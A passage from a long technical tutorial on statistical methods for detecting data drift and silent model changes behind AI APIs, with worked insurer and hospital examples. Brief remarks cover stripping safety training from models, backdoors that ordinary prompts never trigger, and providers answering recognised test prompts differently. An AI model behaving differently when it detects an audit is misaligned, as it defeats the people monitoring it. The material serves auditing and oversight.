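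*Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to monitor a continuous stream using only the model's confidence in its chosen label. After each new observation, the method tries every way of splitting the scores into earlier and later ones and finds the split with the largest difference. It raises an alarm if this difference exceeds a threshold, which rises over time to keep the chance of a false alarm the same at each step. The paper applies the method to a model that was trained on nine of the ten digits and then shown the tenth. Such a monitor can detect new kinds of input only if they change the confidence scores, so it will not raise an alarm if the insurer's model is always wrong about a new type of letter but as confident as it was about the old ones.

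### The suitability filter

A test for change can't show whether accuracy has fallen by more than the deployer will tolerate. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents a method for checking this. The method estimates the probability that each prediction is correct, then compares the average probability on old and new data.

1. For each item in a labelled set, calculate twelve signals from the model's outputs. Some use the probabilities, such as the highest one or the gap between the top two. Others use the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.
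2. Fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, that predicts from these signals whether the model is right.
3. Apply the formula to a separate labelled test set and to the new, unlabelled data. The average for each is its estimated accuracy.
4. Test the null hypothesis that estimated accuracy on the new data is lower by more than the tolerance. If the test rejects it, the model is "suitable" for the new data, and otherwise the result is "inconclusive".

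The last step is a non-inferiority test, like the one the insurer used on its labelled letters. Suppose the formula gives an average of 90% for 2,000 old letters and 88.5% for 2,000 new ones, and the individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the difference is √(15²/2,000 + 15²/2,000), which is 0.47 points. With a tolerance of 3 points, the measured drop of 1.5 points is 3.2 standard errors inside the limit. The p-value is 0.0008, so the model is suitable. With a tolerance of 2 points, the p-value is 0.15 and the result is inconclusive.

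These p-values account for the random choice of letters but not for errors in the formula, which learned from old letters and may be wrong about new ones. If it overstates accuracy on the new letters by 4 points, true accuracy is 84.5% and the drop is 5.5 points, well outside either tolerance. Pouget and colleagues show that the false alarm guarantee (here, against wrongly approving a model) holds if the deployer corrects the tolerance m as follows:

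m′ = m + Δ(test) − Δ(new)

Each Δ is the amount by which the formula overstates accuracy on that data. In the example, m′ = 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, so the model would pass only if its estimated accuracy on the new letters was significantly more than one point higher than on the old ones. But measuring Δ(new) requires correct answers for some new letters, and without them, as the paper acknowledges, the filter has no guarantee.

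### How well the filter worked

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter without this correction, at a tolerance of zero and a significance level of 5%. Their largest trial used a network that identifies land use in satellite images. The filter's result was correct in 82% of experiments on images from the same years as the training data, and in 92% on images from later years. The later figure is higher partly because accuracy had fallen in most of the later sets, where "inconclusive" counted as the correct result. The filter wrongly approved a model in less than 3% of the cases where accuracy had fallen.

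The filter did best on large drops in accuracy. It never approved the model in the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. It made some errors when accuracy had changed by less than that in either direction. The evidence is narrow for nearly 29,000 experiments, because they all reused the same 46 sets of images, many of them overlapping, and three versions of one network.

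The filter often overestimated accuracy on new images, and the overestimate grew as true accuracy fell. At a tolerance of zero, the overestimate did little harm because accuracy fell faster than the overestimate grew. It matters more at a tolerance that a deployer would normally set. If accuracy falls by 7 points and the filter overstates it by 3, the drop looks like 4 points, and the model can pass at a tolerance of 5. In a separate trial with a tolerance of 5 points, Pouget and colleagues found that errors in the formula led to more wrong approvals.

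The filter does not cover label shift. Its result is an average, so an approved model may still do badly on a small group of inputs. A poor choice of signals can also make the filter dangerous. When it used only the spread of the logits, it wrongly approved the model in 81% of cases where accuracy had fallen on later images.

### Continuous monitoring without correct answers

The filter tests one batch of data, and its errors would accumulate again if a deployer repeated it every day. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) instead adapts the monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas from the last section, whose guarantee holds at all times. A second model is trained to predict, from the input, how large the first model's error will be. Its predictions can be rough, because the monitor uses them only to separate inputs likely to cause large errors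 from the rest.

For the hospital, the method would work as follows. On labelled X-rays, the first model errs 6% of the time. The second model marks 5% of the X-rays as probable errors, of which 4 percentage points are real errors and 1 point is correct readings marked by mistake. Some months later, it marks 12%. If mistaken marks still make up at most 1% of X-rays, then at least 11% of the readings are now wrong, and accuracy has clearly fallen. (The full method also allows for sampling error in each of these figures.)

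The guarantee holds only if mistaken marks do not become more common. If they rose to 8% of X-rays because the second model wrongly marked more images from a new scanner, the same 12% could occur with no loss of accuracy. The hospital can't check whether mistaken marks have become more common without correct answers.

The researchers made artificial shifts by leaving some groups out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. The method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, it detected 48% of harmful shifts between states and years, and 2% of its alarms were false. The two detection rates aren't directly comparable, because a shift in the artificial trials counted as harmful only if the same monitor detected it when given the true errors, while in the census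 trial any increase in error counted, however small.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach without a second model. The method marks an input as a probable error if the model's highest confidence score is below a threshold. It also uses a weaker assumption, which allows mistaken marks to become more common if missed errors increase by at least as much.

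The monitor is for models that keep adjusting their weights to new inputs while in use. On photographs with steadily increasing noise, it raised an alarm soon after a monitor that had all the correct answers did. It raised no alarm on a stream with no shift or on satellite images where accuracy fell by less than the tolerance. These experiments used a total false alarm rate of 20%.

The evidence is weaker for models whose weights stay fixed, which most deployers use. For a fixed model, the assumption held when the noise increased gradually, but failed throughout a stream of photographs that had severe noise from the start. An alarm on that stream would have been correct, because accuracy had fallen, but the guarantee did not apply. Schirmer and colleagues leave a better way of setting the threshold for fixed models to future work.

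Another approach is to measure disagreement between versions of a model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a network with a probability distribution over possible last layers instead of a single last layer. They draw many layers from this distribution, measure how often each one disagrees with the network's usual answer on a sample of inputs, and record the highest rate. The monitor raises an alarm if this rate is higher than in 95% of samples of familiar data. The idea is that versions that fit the old data about equally well will disagree more on inputs the network handles badly. The 5% false alarm rate applies to each check separately.

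### Which methods a deployer can run

Some of these methods require changing the model or inspecting its internals, so a deployer with black-box access cannot use them.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Correct answers for old data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing predicted labels | Labels | Only to estimate how common each class is |
| Comparing confidence scores | Probabilities | No |
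| Suitability filter | Probabilities, preferably logits | Yes, two separate sets |
| Second model that predicts errors | Outputs on labelled inputs | Yes, enough to train it |
| Monitoring low confidence, fixed model | Probabilities | Yes |
| Disagreement between last layers | A specially trained network | Yes, for training |

The insurer can't use the disagreement method unless its provider builds the monitor into the model. Nguyen and colleagues note that an earlier method by Tom Ginsberg and colleagues also requires further training of the model and access to its original training data. Schirmer and colleagues found that confidence scores worked poorly for models that adapt only their last layer, so they had to use the network's internal representation of each input, which a black-box deployer can't see.

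The deployer can use part of the suitability filter. Seven of its twelve signals need only the probabilities, and the deployer can fit the formula itself if it has enough labelled letters. On satellite images from the training years, the best of these seven signals used alone gave the right decision 74% of the time, compared with 82% for all twelve. Most of the difference came from "inconclusive" results for suitable models, so using the one signal reduces the test's power but adds few wrong approvals.

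A second model that predicts errors needs no confidence scores, so it suits a service that returns only labels, but it needs a lot of labelled data. If the insurer's model errs on 10% of letters, 2,000 labelled letters contain only 200 errors. The second model has to learn what a difficult letter looks like from these, and the insurer must keep some of them back to set the threshold.

With any method, the deployer must decide what to do after an alarm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises recent detection methods for omitting this step. The obvious response is to have someone label a random sample of recent inputs and measure accuracy directly. The insurer should also do this at regular intervals even without an alarm, because a change like the regulator's ruling would not trigger any of these monitors. If the insurer knows the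 original accuracy precisely, about 130 labelled letters give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 82%, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

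## Has the provider changed the model behind the interface?

In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded some answers from its Claude models, and the problem went unnoticed for weeks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one of the models. Providers may also deliberately compress a model to save money, train it further, or rewrite its system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before each request.

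A deployer can look for such changes without knowing the correct answers, by sending the same prompts as before and comparing the outputs. This comparison doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. In the first section's example, 80 of the insurer's letters went to a different desk after an update, although accuracy stayed at 93%.

The comparison is easy if the model always returns the same output for the same input. The hospital can rerun 500 saved X-rays, and a changed reading shows that something in the system has changed. If all 500 readings are the same, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of readings on similar X-rays have changed, though the provider may still have changed the model. Language models are harder to test because their answers vary from run to run, so the deployer has to compare distributions of answers.

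### Two possible references

Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. The deployer collects one sample of answers from a reference and another from the service as it is now, with the same prompts and settings. The null hypothesis is that the distribution P of reference answers y equals the distribution Q of the service's answers:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every tested prompt x

If the model's weights are public, as with Meta's Llama models, the deployer can run its own copy and compare its answers with the service's to test whether the provider is serving the model it advertises. The deployer can instead compare the service's current answers with ones it saved earlier, but this only tests whether the service has changed since then, so a provider that has served the wrong model since the first day would pass.

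For closed models such as GPT and Claude, only the second reference exists. The insurer uses a closed model, so it must save answers before it suspects a change.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that works with either reference and needs only text. It measures the distance between two sets of answers with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each set and between the sets:

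MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to a prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the service, E is an average over many such pairs, and k is a measure of similarity called a kernel.

Suppose the insurer's model answers in one word, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. For one letter, the model used to answer "complaint" 70% of the time and "claim" 30%, and it now gives each answer half the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two new answers match with probability 0.5, as do an old answer and a new one. The MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed.

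Longer answers rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues use a kernel based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two texts differ. For example, "paid on 3 May" and "paid on 4 May" differ at one of 13 positions. The kernel is quick to calculate, but the resulting MMD can be zero for two different distributions.

The insurer can use a permutation test to check whether the measured distance is larger than chance would produce, shuffling the old and new answers together as in the earlier test for typos in summaries. A deployer with the public weights can instead generate many pairs of reference samples and measure how far apart they typically are.

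In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, at a false alarm rate of 5%. (A watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words that identifies text as machine-made.) Those simulations compared tokens, but many services return only characters, and the test is weaker on characters. The table shows its power on characters when the reference was Llama-3.1 8B.

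| What the service actually ran | Power |
| --- | --- |
| A model from another family | 100% |
| The same model in 4-bit form | 100% |
| The previous version, Llama-3 8B | 76% |
| The larger Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| The same model in 8-bit form | 7% |

The test flagged the 8-bit form barely more often than it raised false alarms. It was good at detecting further training, even when the training had nothing to do with the prompts. After Llama-3 8B was trained on one pass through 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's writing about Wikipedia topics. This is encouraging for deployers, who can't test every topic, but the test could still miss a change designed to affect only certain inputs.

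### The audit of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models at nine providers, a total of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider). They compared each endpoint with two references, Meta's weights run at 32-bit and at 16-bit precision, and counted a difference only if the endpoint differed from both at a 1% significance level. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the repeats found a difference. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than $1.

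The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all four at Perplexity and three of the four at Amazon Bedrock. Every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Its answers also varied less than the reference's, which could be due to different sampling settings or a different model.

A pass is weaker evidence. Together AI disclosed that it compressed models, yet all its endpoints passed, probably because the test has so little power against mild compression. (Liang co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

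The MMD is also a poor guide to differences in accuracy. On a set of programming problems, it explained only about 39% of the variation in those differences. In some pairs the MMD was large although accuracy was almost the same, often because both versions failed nearly every problem but in different ways. For example, in one pair, one version wrote faulty code while the other wrote nonsense.

### Ranking each answer against local ones

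A test that sends the same prompt ten times is expensive and easy for a provider to notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt only once but needs a local copy of the model.

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy.
3. Score every answer with the local copy. At each position, the most probable next token has rank 1, the second most probable has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
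4. For each prompt, calculate the share of local answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. Test whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test does this by comparing the sorted shares with evenly spaced values.

If the service runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the scores of the local answers. If it runs a damaged version that picks improbable tokens more often, the shares cluster towards 1. The test would miss a change that altered the answers but not the distribution of their scores.

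Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends only some requests to a compressed model. They varied that share from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over the range. A test that cannot detect the substitution would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate. The table compares their test with the MMD test, each limited to 100 answers from the service.

| Compressed model | Rank test | MMD test |
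| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test's advantage is clear for two of the 4-bit models, but neither test is much use against 8-bit compression.

On real services, the two tests mostly agreed. Both nearly always found a difference for the Llama model at the providers Nebius and Novita. They disagreed about a Mistral model at Hugging Face, where the MMD test found a difference in every trial and the rank test in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Shifting a text by one character can destroy almost every match in the MMD test's Hamming kernel. For example, "paid on 3 May" with and without a leading space matches at no position. When Zhu and colleagues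 restored the space, the MMD test found a difference in only 21% of trials. A deployer should therefore read some of the answers before accusing a provider of changing the model.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Log-probabilities contain far more information than text. In an earlier example, the probability of "complaint" fell from 95% to 55% and that of "claim" rose from 5% to 45%, but the label stayed the same. The log-probabilities changed from −0.05 to −0.60 for "complaint" and from −3.00 to −0.80 for "claim".

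In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use this to monitor a service with the one-letter prompt "x" and a single token of output. They send the prompt ten times before and ten times after a possible change. For each token in the returned lists, they average the log-probability in each period and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic is the mean of these differences, which is 1.37 in the example. The rounding errors described earlier make the log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model is the same, so a permutation test checks whether the statistic is larger than this noise would explain.

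The researchers compared the method with two others on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The alterations, many of them tiny, included further training, added noise and the removal of some weights. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

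| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.67 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of further training. One prompt is enough because most changes to a model affect all its outputs a little. A change that only made answers shorter might not affect the first token, so the method could miss it.

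The main limitation is access to log-probabilities, which only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned. A provider can also restrict access later. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raises the cost of using the method there.

The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They needed a very strict alarm rule because an ordinary 5% test, applied to about 375,000 hourly comparisons (42.8 endpoint-years), would have raised some 19,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed. They raised an alarm only when the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule has no proven false alarm rate, and nobody has confirmed the 37 changes.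 When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

Some of the changes were probably harmless. At one endpoint the token names changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. The method can't distinguish a new model from new serving software. The researchers argue that customers should hear about either, because both can alter results.

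### Prompts on the border between two answers

The 2026 paper that opened this section offers a method for services that return only text. It looks for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature T, if the scores (logits) of the two leading tokens differ by d, the probability of the first is

1/(1 + exp(−d/T))

Suppose two tokens are tied, so d = 0 and each has a probability of 50%, and an update then raises d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises only to 50.25%, and a deployer would need about 250,000 samples to detect the change reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a few samples are enough. If d had been 1 before the update, the model would choose the first token practically every time at this temperature, both before and after the update. Low temperature therefore makes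 border inputs extremely sensitive to change, but it makes all other prompts almost useless for detecting it.

Rounding makes exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never occur. The method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), finds them by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The deployer then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to collect reference answers. Each later check sends each of the five prompts three times, for a total of 15 very short requests.

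Chauvin and colleagues average the difference between old and new token frequencies over the five prompts. A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever one of the two tied tokens failed to appear, but with three samples per prompt this happens by chance 25% of the time, so about three in four checks of five prompts would give a false alarm. On a wider set of small changes to nine models, the averaging method achieved an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The MMD test reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

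B3IT found border inputs for at most 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, it checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight shifts that lasted at least four days. Together AI's change log confirmed one of them, recording that on 29 January 2026 the company began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. The other seven are unconfirmed. B3IT loses most of its sensitivity on services that no longer let customers lower the temperature, such as Claude Opus 4.7.

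### Has one behaviour changed by more than a tolerance?

All the tests so far look for any difference, but the insurer may not mind different wording as long as its summaries don't become ruder or leave out more facts. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) test whether one stated behaviour has changed by more than a set tolerance. The deployer needs a way to score that behaviour from 0 to 1, such as software that rates how toxic a text is.

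The test is an e-process, like the bets in the section on continuous monitoring. For each prompt, the deployer scores an answer from the original model (b) and one from the current model (b′). It starts with €1 and multiplies its money by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε)

Here ε is the tolerance, and φ is a small neural network trained on earlier scores to tell the two models apart. Its outputs stay between −½ and ½, so the money never becomes negative. The distance between the models is the largest average gap φ(b) − φ(b′) that any such network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1. The deployer then can't expect to win, so an alarm at €20 again keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

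In one experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models and tested for a change in toxicity, with the tolerance set to zero. For Llama, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When the model was unchanged, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

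The tolerance ε is hard to choose because it isn't in familiar units such as percentage points. Richter and colleagues choose it by measuring the distance produced by a change they consider acceptable. For translation quality, they used the distance between Llama's translations with and without worked examples in the prompt. They then compared Llama with a multilingual model, Aya-23-8B, and the test nearly always raised an alarm after 100 samples. Aya was much better, with an average score of 0.30 compared with Llama's 0.17. An alarm therefore means that the behaviour has changed, and the deployer has to check the scores to see whether it has improved.

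The insurer can use saved answers if the original model is no longer available, but it can check only as many prompts as it saved. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed to find backdoors, because ordinary prompts may never trigger them.

### When the serving software causes the difference

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) are much less optimistic about text-only tests in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. They found that even when 8-bit versions of smaller models gave every answer, the MMD test's power was below 20% and usually close to the 5% false alarm rate. The test did better on models with 70 billion weights, but its power fell to about 5% there too when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version.

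Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish compressed models' text from text by the original models, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model to identify itself usually reveals no more than the name of its model family, and a system prompt can make it give another model's name.

Accuracy tests didn't reliably reveal compression either, because it often did little harm. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B scored 77.8%, compared with 78.2% for the original. A deployer that cares only about accuracy could accept such a change, but not every 8-bit version is harmless. The smaller Llama-3 8B scored 20.4% on a mathematics benchmark, while its 8-bit version scored 15.2%.

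Cai and colleagues also found differences that had nothing to do with the choice of model. They sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature zero and ran the same two models on their own machines. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly, and log-probabilities varied with the serving software and the type of GPU. They conclude that a difference in outputs can't be fully trusted as proof of substitution. They also cite Gao and colleagues to say that even Together AI's outputs can be far from the reference, but this is weaker evidence than their own measurements because all of Together AI's endpoints passed Gao and colleagues' audit.

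If the insurer's summaries have changed, it has reason to check them whatever the cause. But before it accuses the provider of selling a cheaper model under a false name, it must rule out innocent causes.

### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to rule out these causes statistically. Its null hypothesis covers a range of honest ways to serve a model, with different temperatures, system prompts, levels of compression and repetition penalties. The test is meant to detect a provider that secretly sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model.

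The method needs the public weights. The deployer sends 200 prompts, once each, and uses its own copy of the model to calculate a score, z, for each answer. A token's surprisal is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave it. The score is the answer's total surprisal minus the expected total, divided by the standard deviation. For example, suppose the model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10% at each of 30 positions. An answer should contain about three of the less likely tokens. An answer with eight of them has z = 3.04.

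An honest provider's use of a higher temperature makes all the answers more surprising, while substituting another model for 10% of requests makes only some of them very surprising. API-TAIL therefore first finds the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. It then counts the answers with z above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the deployer simulates 16 to 19 honest configurations and finds the count that each exceeds at most 5% of the time. The threshold is the highest of these counts, which was between five and eight answers out of 200 in the experiments.

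Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that appeared honest based on their documentation and a short check. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each endpoint. When 10% of answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took up to eight minutes on one GPU. The rank and MMD tests, calibrated on the same range of honest configurations, never detected 10% substitution in the main comparison. The researchers adapted these two tests themselves, and most of their MMD trials used only two answers per prompt, but the MMD test still detected nothing in a separate check with ten.

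API-TAIL performed worst at detecting the previous release of the same model, served by the model's developer. With long answers, its power was never above 7%, even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release. All these results come from the method's own developers, so an independent test would be useful.

The list of honest configurations largely determines what the test can find. When Mei and colleagues left out the penalties for repeating words, the false alarm rate at the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% in one setting. Their list also counts some compressed versions as honest, and the test almost never flagged three endpoints that served a Qwen model in 4-bit form. A deployer that objects to compression would need a different list or a different test.

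Cai and colleagues would prefer to verify the model through hardware. Some recent processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can certify which software and weights it is running. In their trial, using it reduced the number of tokens generated per second by about 3% under heavy load. However, the provider has to agree to install it, and a certificate for the weights doesn't show whether the model is accurate.

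### Choosing a test and responding to an alarm

The choice depends mainly on whether the weights are public and what the service returns.

| Test | Reference | What the service must return | Typical requests per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD test | Weights or saved answers | Text | 250 |
| Rank test | Weights | Text | 100 |
| Log-probability tracking | Saved outputs | Log-probabilities | 10, one token each |
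| B3IT | Saved answers | Text at temperature zero | 15, one token each |
| Behavioural-shift test | Original model or saved answers | Text | 100 to 2,000 |
| API-TAIL | Weights | Text | 200 |

The insurer can't use the rank test or API-TAIL because the model it uses is closed. It could run log-probability tracking or B3IT every day for very little money, and run the larger tests only when one of these raises an alarm. Only the behavioural-shift test keeps its false alarm guarantee under repeated checks. The insurer should first run any other test for a few weeks to see how often it raises an alarm, ideally on a version that the provider has promised not to change.

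After an alarm, the insurer should repeat the check to rule out a temporary fault, then run its 2,000 labelled letters again and count the flips. If the paired test shows that any loss of accuracy is within the tolerance, the insurer can keep using the model and save a new set of reference answers.

Even without an alarm, the insurer should run the labelled letters from time to time. A one-letter prompt may not reveal a change that affects only handwritten French letters, and a provider that recognises the test prompts could answer them with the old model.

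## What must be true of the test data for these results to hold?

The p-values and confidence intervals in the previous sections account for chance in the choice of test items, but not for faults in the test data. They are valid only if the items represent the inputs the model receives in use, the items are independent, the scores are correct, and the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If one of these assumptions is false, collecting more data of the same kind makes the result more precise but does not correct it.

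### Weighting results by actual use

An operational profile gives the probability of each kind of input in actual use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates its importance with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the network's accuracy on random photos of German cats and dogs would be 90.7%. Both testers would get this figure if they weighted their results by the actual proportions.

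A model's accuracy in use is Σ w_k a_k, where w_k is the share of inputs in use that are of kind k and a_k is the model's accuracy on that kind. Suppose the insurer's test set has 1,900 typed letters and 100 handwritten ones. With the accuracies from the first section, 95% on typed letters and 75% on handwritten ones, the model's accuracy is 94% on the test set but 87% on post that is 40% handwritten.

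Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error is

√(Σ w_k² a_k(1 − a_k)/n_k)

where n_k is the number of test items of kind k. Here that is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for 2,000 letters chosen at random from the post. The reweighted test set therefore gives no more information than about 370 random letters, because only 100 letters represent 40% of the post. Adding 200 handwritten letters would reduce the standard error to 1.0 point, while adding 200 typed ones would hardly change it. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) describes a way to combine such weights with cheap extra information, such as a judge model's scores.

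The insurer can estimate the profile by counting the kinds of letter in its recent post, without knowing the correct answer for any of them. If it is unsure of the proportions, it can calculate accuracy for several. Accuracy in use would fall from 89% to 85% as the share of handwritten letters rose from 30% to 50%. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly weights four benchmarks by their assumed importance and reports how other weights would change the result.

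Reweighting can't account for kinds of letter that weren't tested, such as the phone photos mentioned earlier. The kinds must also be narrow, and Wiesbrock recommends dividing them until the failure rate is probably the same for all inputs of one kind, although each division leaves fewer test items per kind.

A weighted average can also hide a failure that affects one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to fail to detect at most one person in 100 million on the track. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average miss rate roughly meets the limit, although the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. The deployer should therefore set a separate limit for any group it must protect.

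Public benchmarks can differ greatly from a deployer's inputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. Most real queries are harmless, so some difference is inevitable. As stated in the paper, the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

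### ChatGPT and the prime numbers

A well-known study shows how an unrepresentative test set can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the paper's first version, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and Scientific American soon reported the fall in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

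*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) tested the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A test set of only primes can't distinguish a model that recognises primes from one that calls every number prime. A paired test on the original 500 primes would have given a tiny p-value, and adding more primes would only have made it smaller.

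Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in a revised version of the study. On the enlarged set, GPT-4's overall accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Accuracy on primes fell as before, but accuracy on composites rose from 70.4% to 99.8%. An equal split is as arbitrary as a set of only primes, so the table reweights these results for other proportions.

| Share of primes | March accuracy | June accuracy |
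| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (first version of the study) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 24% | 77% | 76% |
| 11% (all whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000) | 73% | 89% |

The June version would have been more accurate for a user who asked about random numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. But a program that always answered "composite" would also score 89%, so a single accuracy figure is a poor summary, and separate figures for primes and composites are needed to show what changed.

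Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but found no evidence that it had lost ability. Their evidence for the change in behaviour is strong. Their claim that both versions were equally bad at identifying primes is weaker, because they tested only composites with no factor below 30, which make up about one in twenty composites in that range. On ordinary composites, the March version was right 70.4% of the time, whereas a model that always answered "prime" would never have been right. The March version may have achieved this just by spotting even numbers and multiples of five, which would not show much mathematical ability.

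The June version had also stopped following an instruction to think step by step, and its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March. The instruction had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it made almost no difference in June. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a change in behaviour can break a customer's application just as a lost ability can. The remedy may differ, because a new prompt can sometimes restore the old behaviour but not a lost ability.

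### Items that succeed or fail together

Many of the insurer's 2,000 test letters may follow the same templates. If the model misreads one letter, it will probably misread others from the same template, so each extra letter from that template adds little information. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups (here, templates) rather than within them. It is 1 if the model reads either all or none of the letters in each group correctly, and 0 if results from the same group are no more alike than results from different groups.

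With groups of m items, the variance of the measured accuracy is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of 10 with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The insurer's 2,000 letters therefore provide as much information as 2,000/3.7 ≈ 540 independent letters. The standard error is √3.7 ≈ 1.9 times what it would be if all 2,000 letters were independent.

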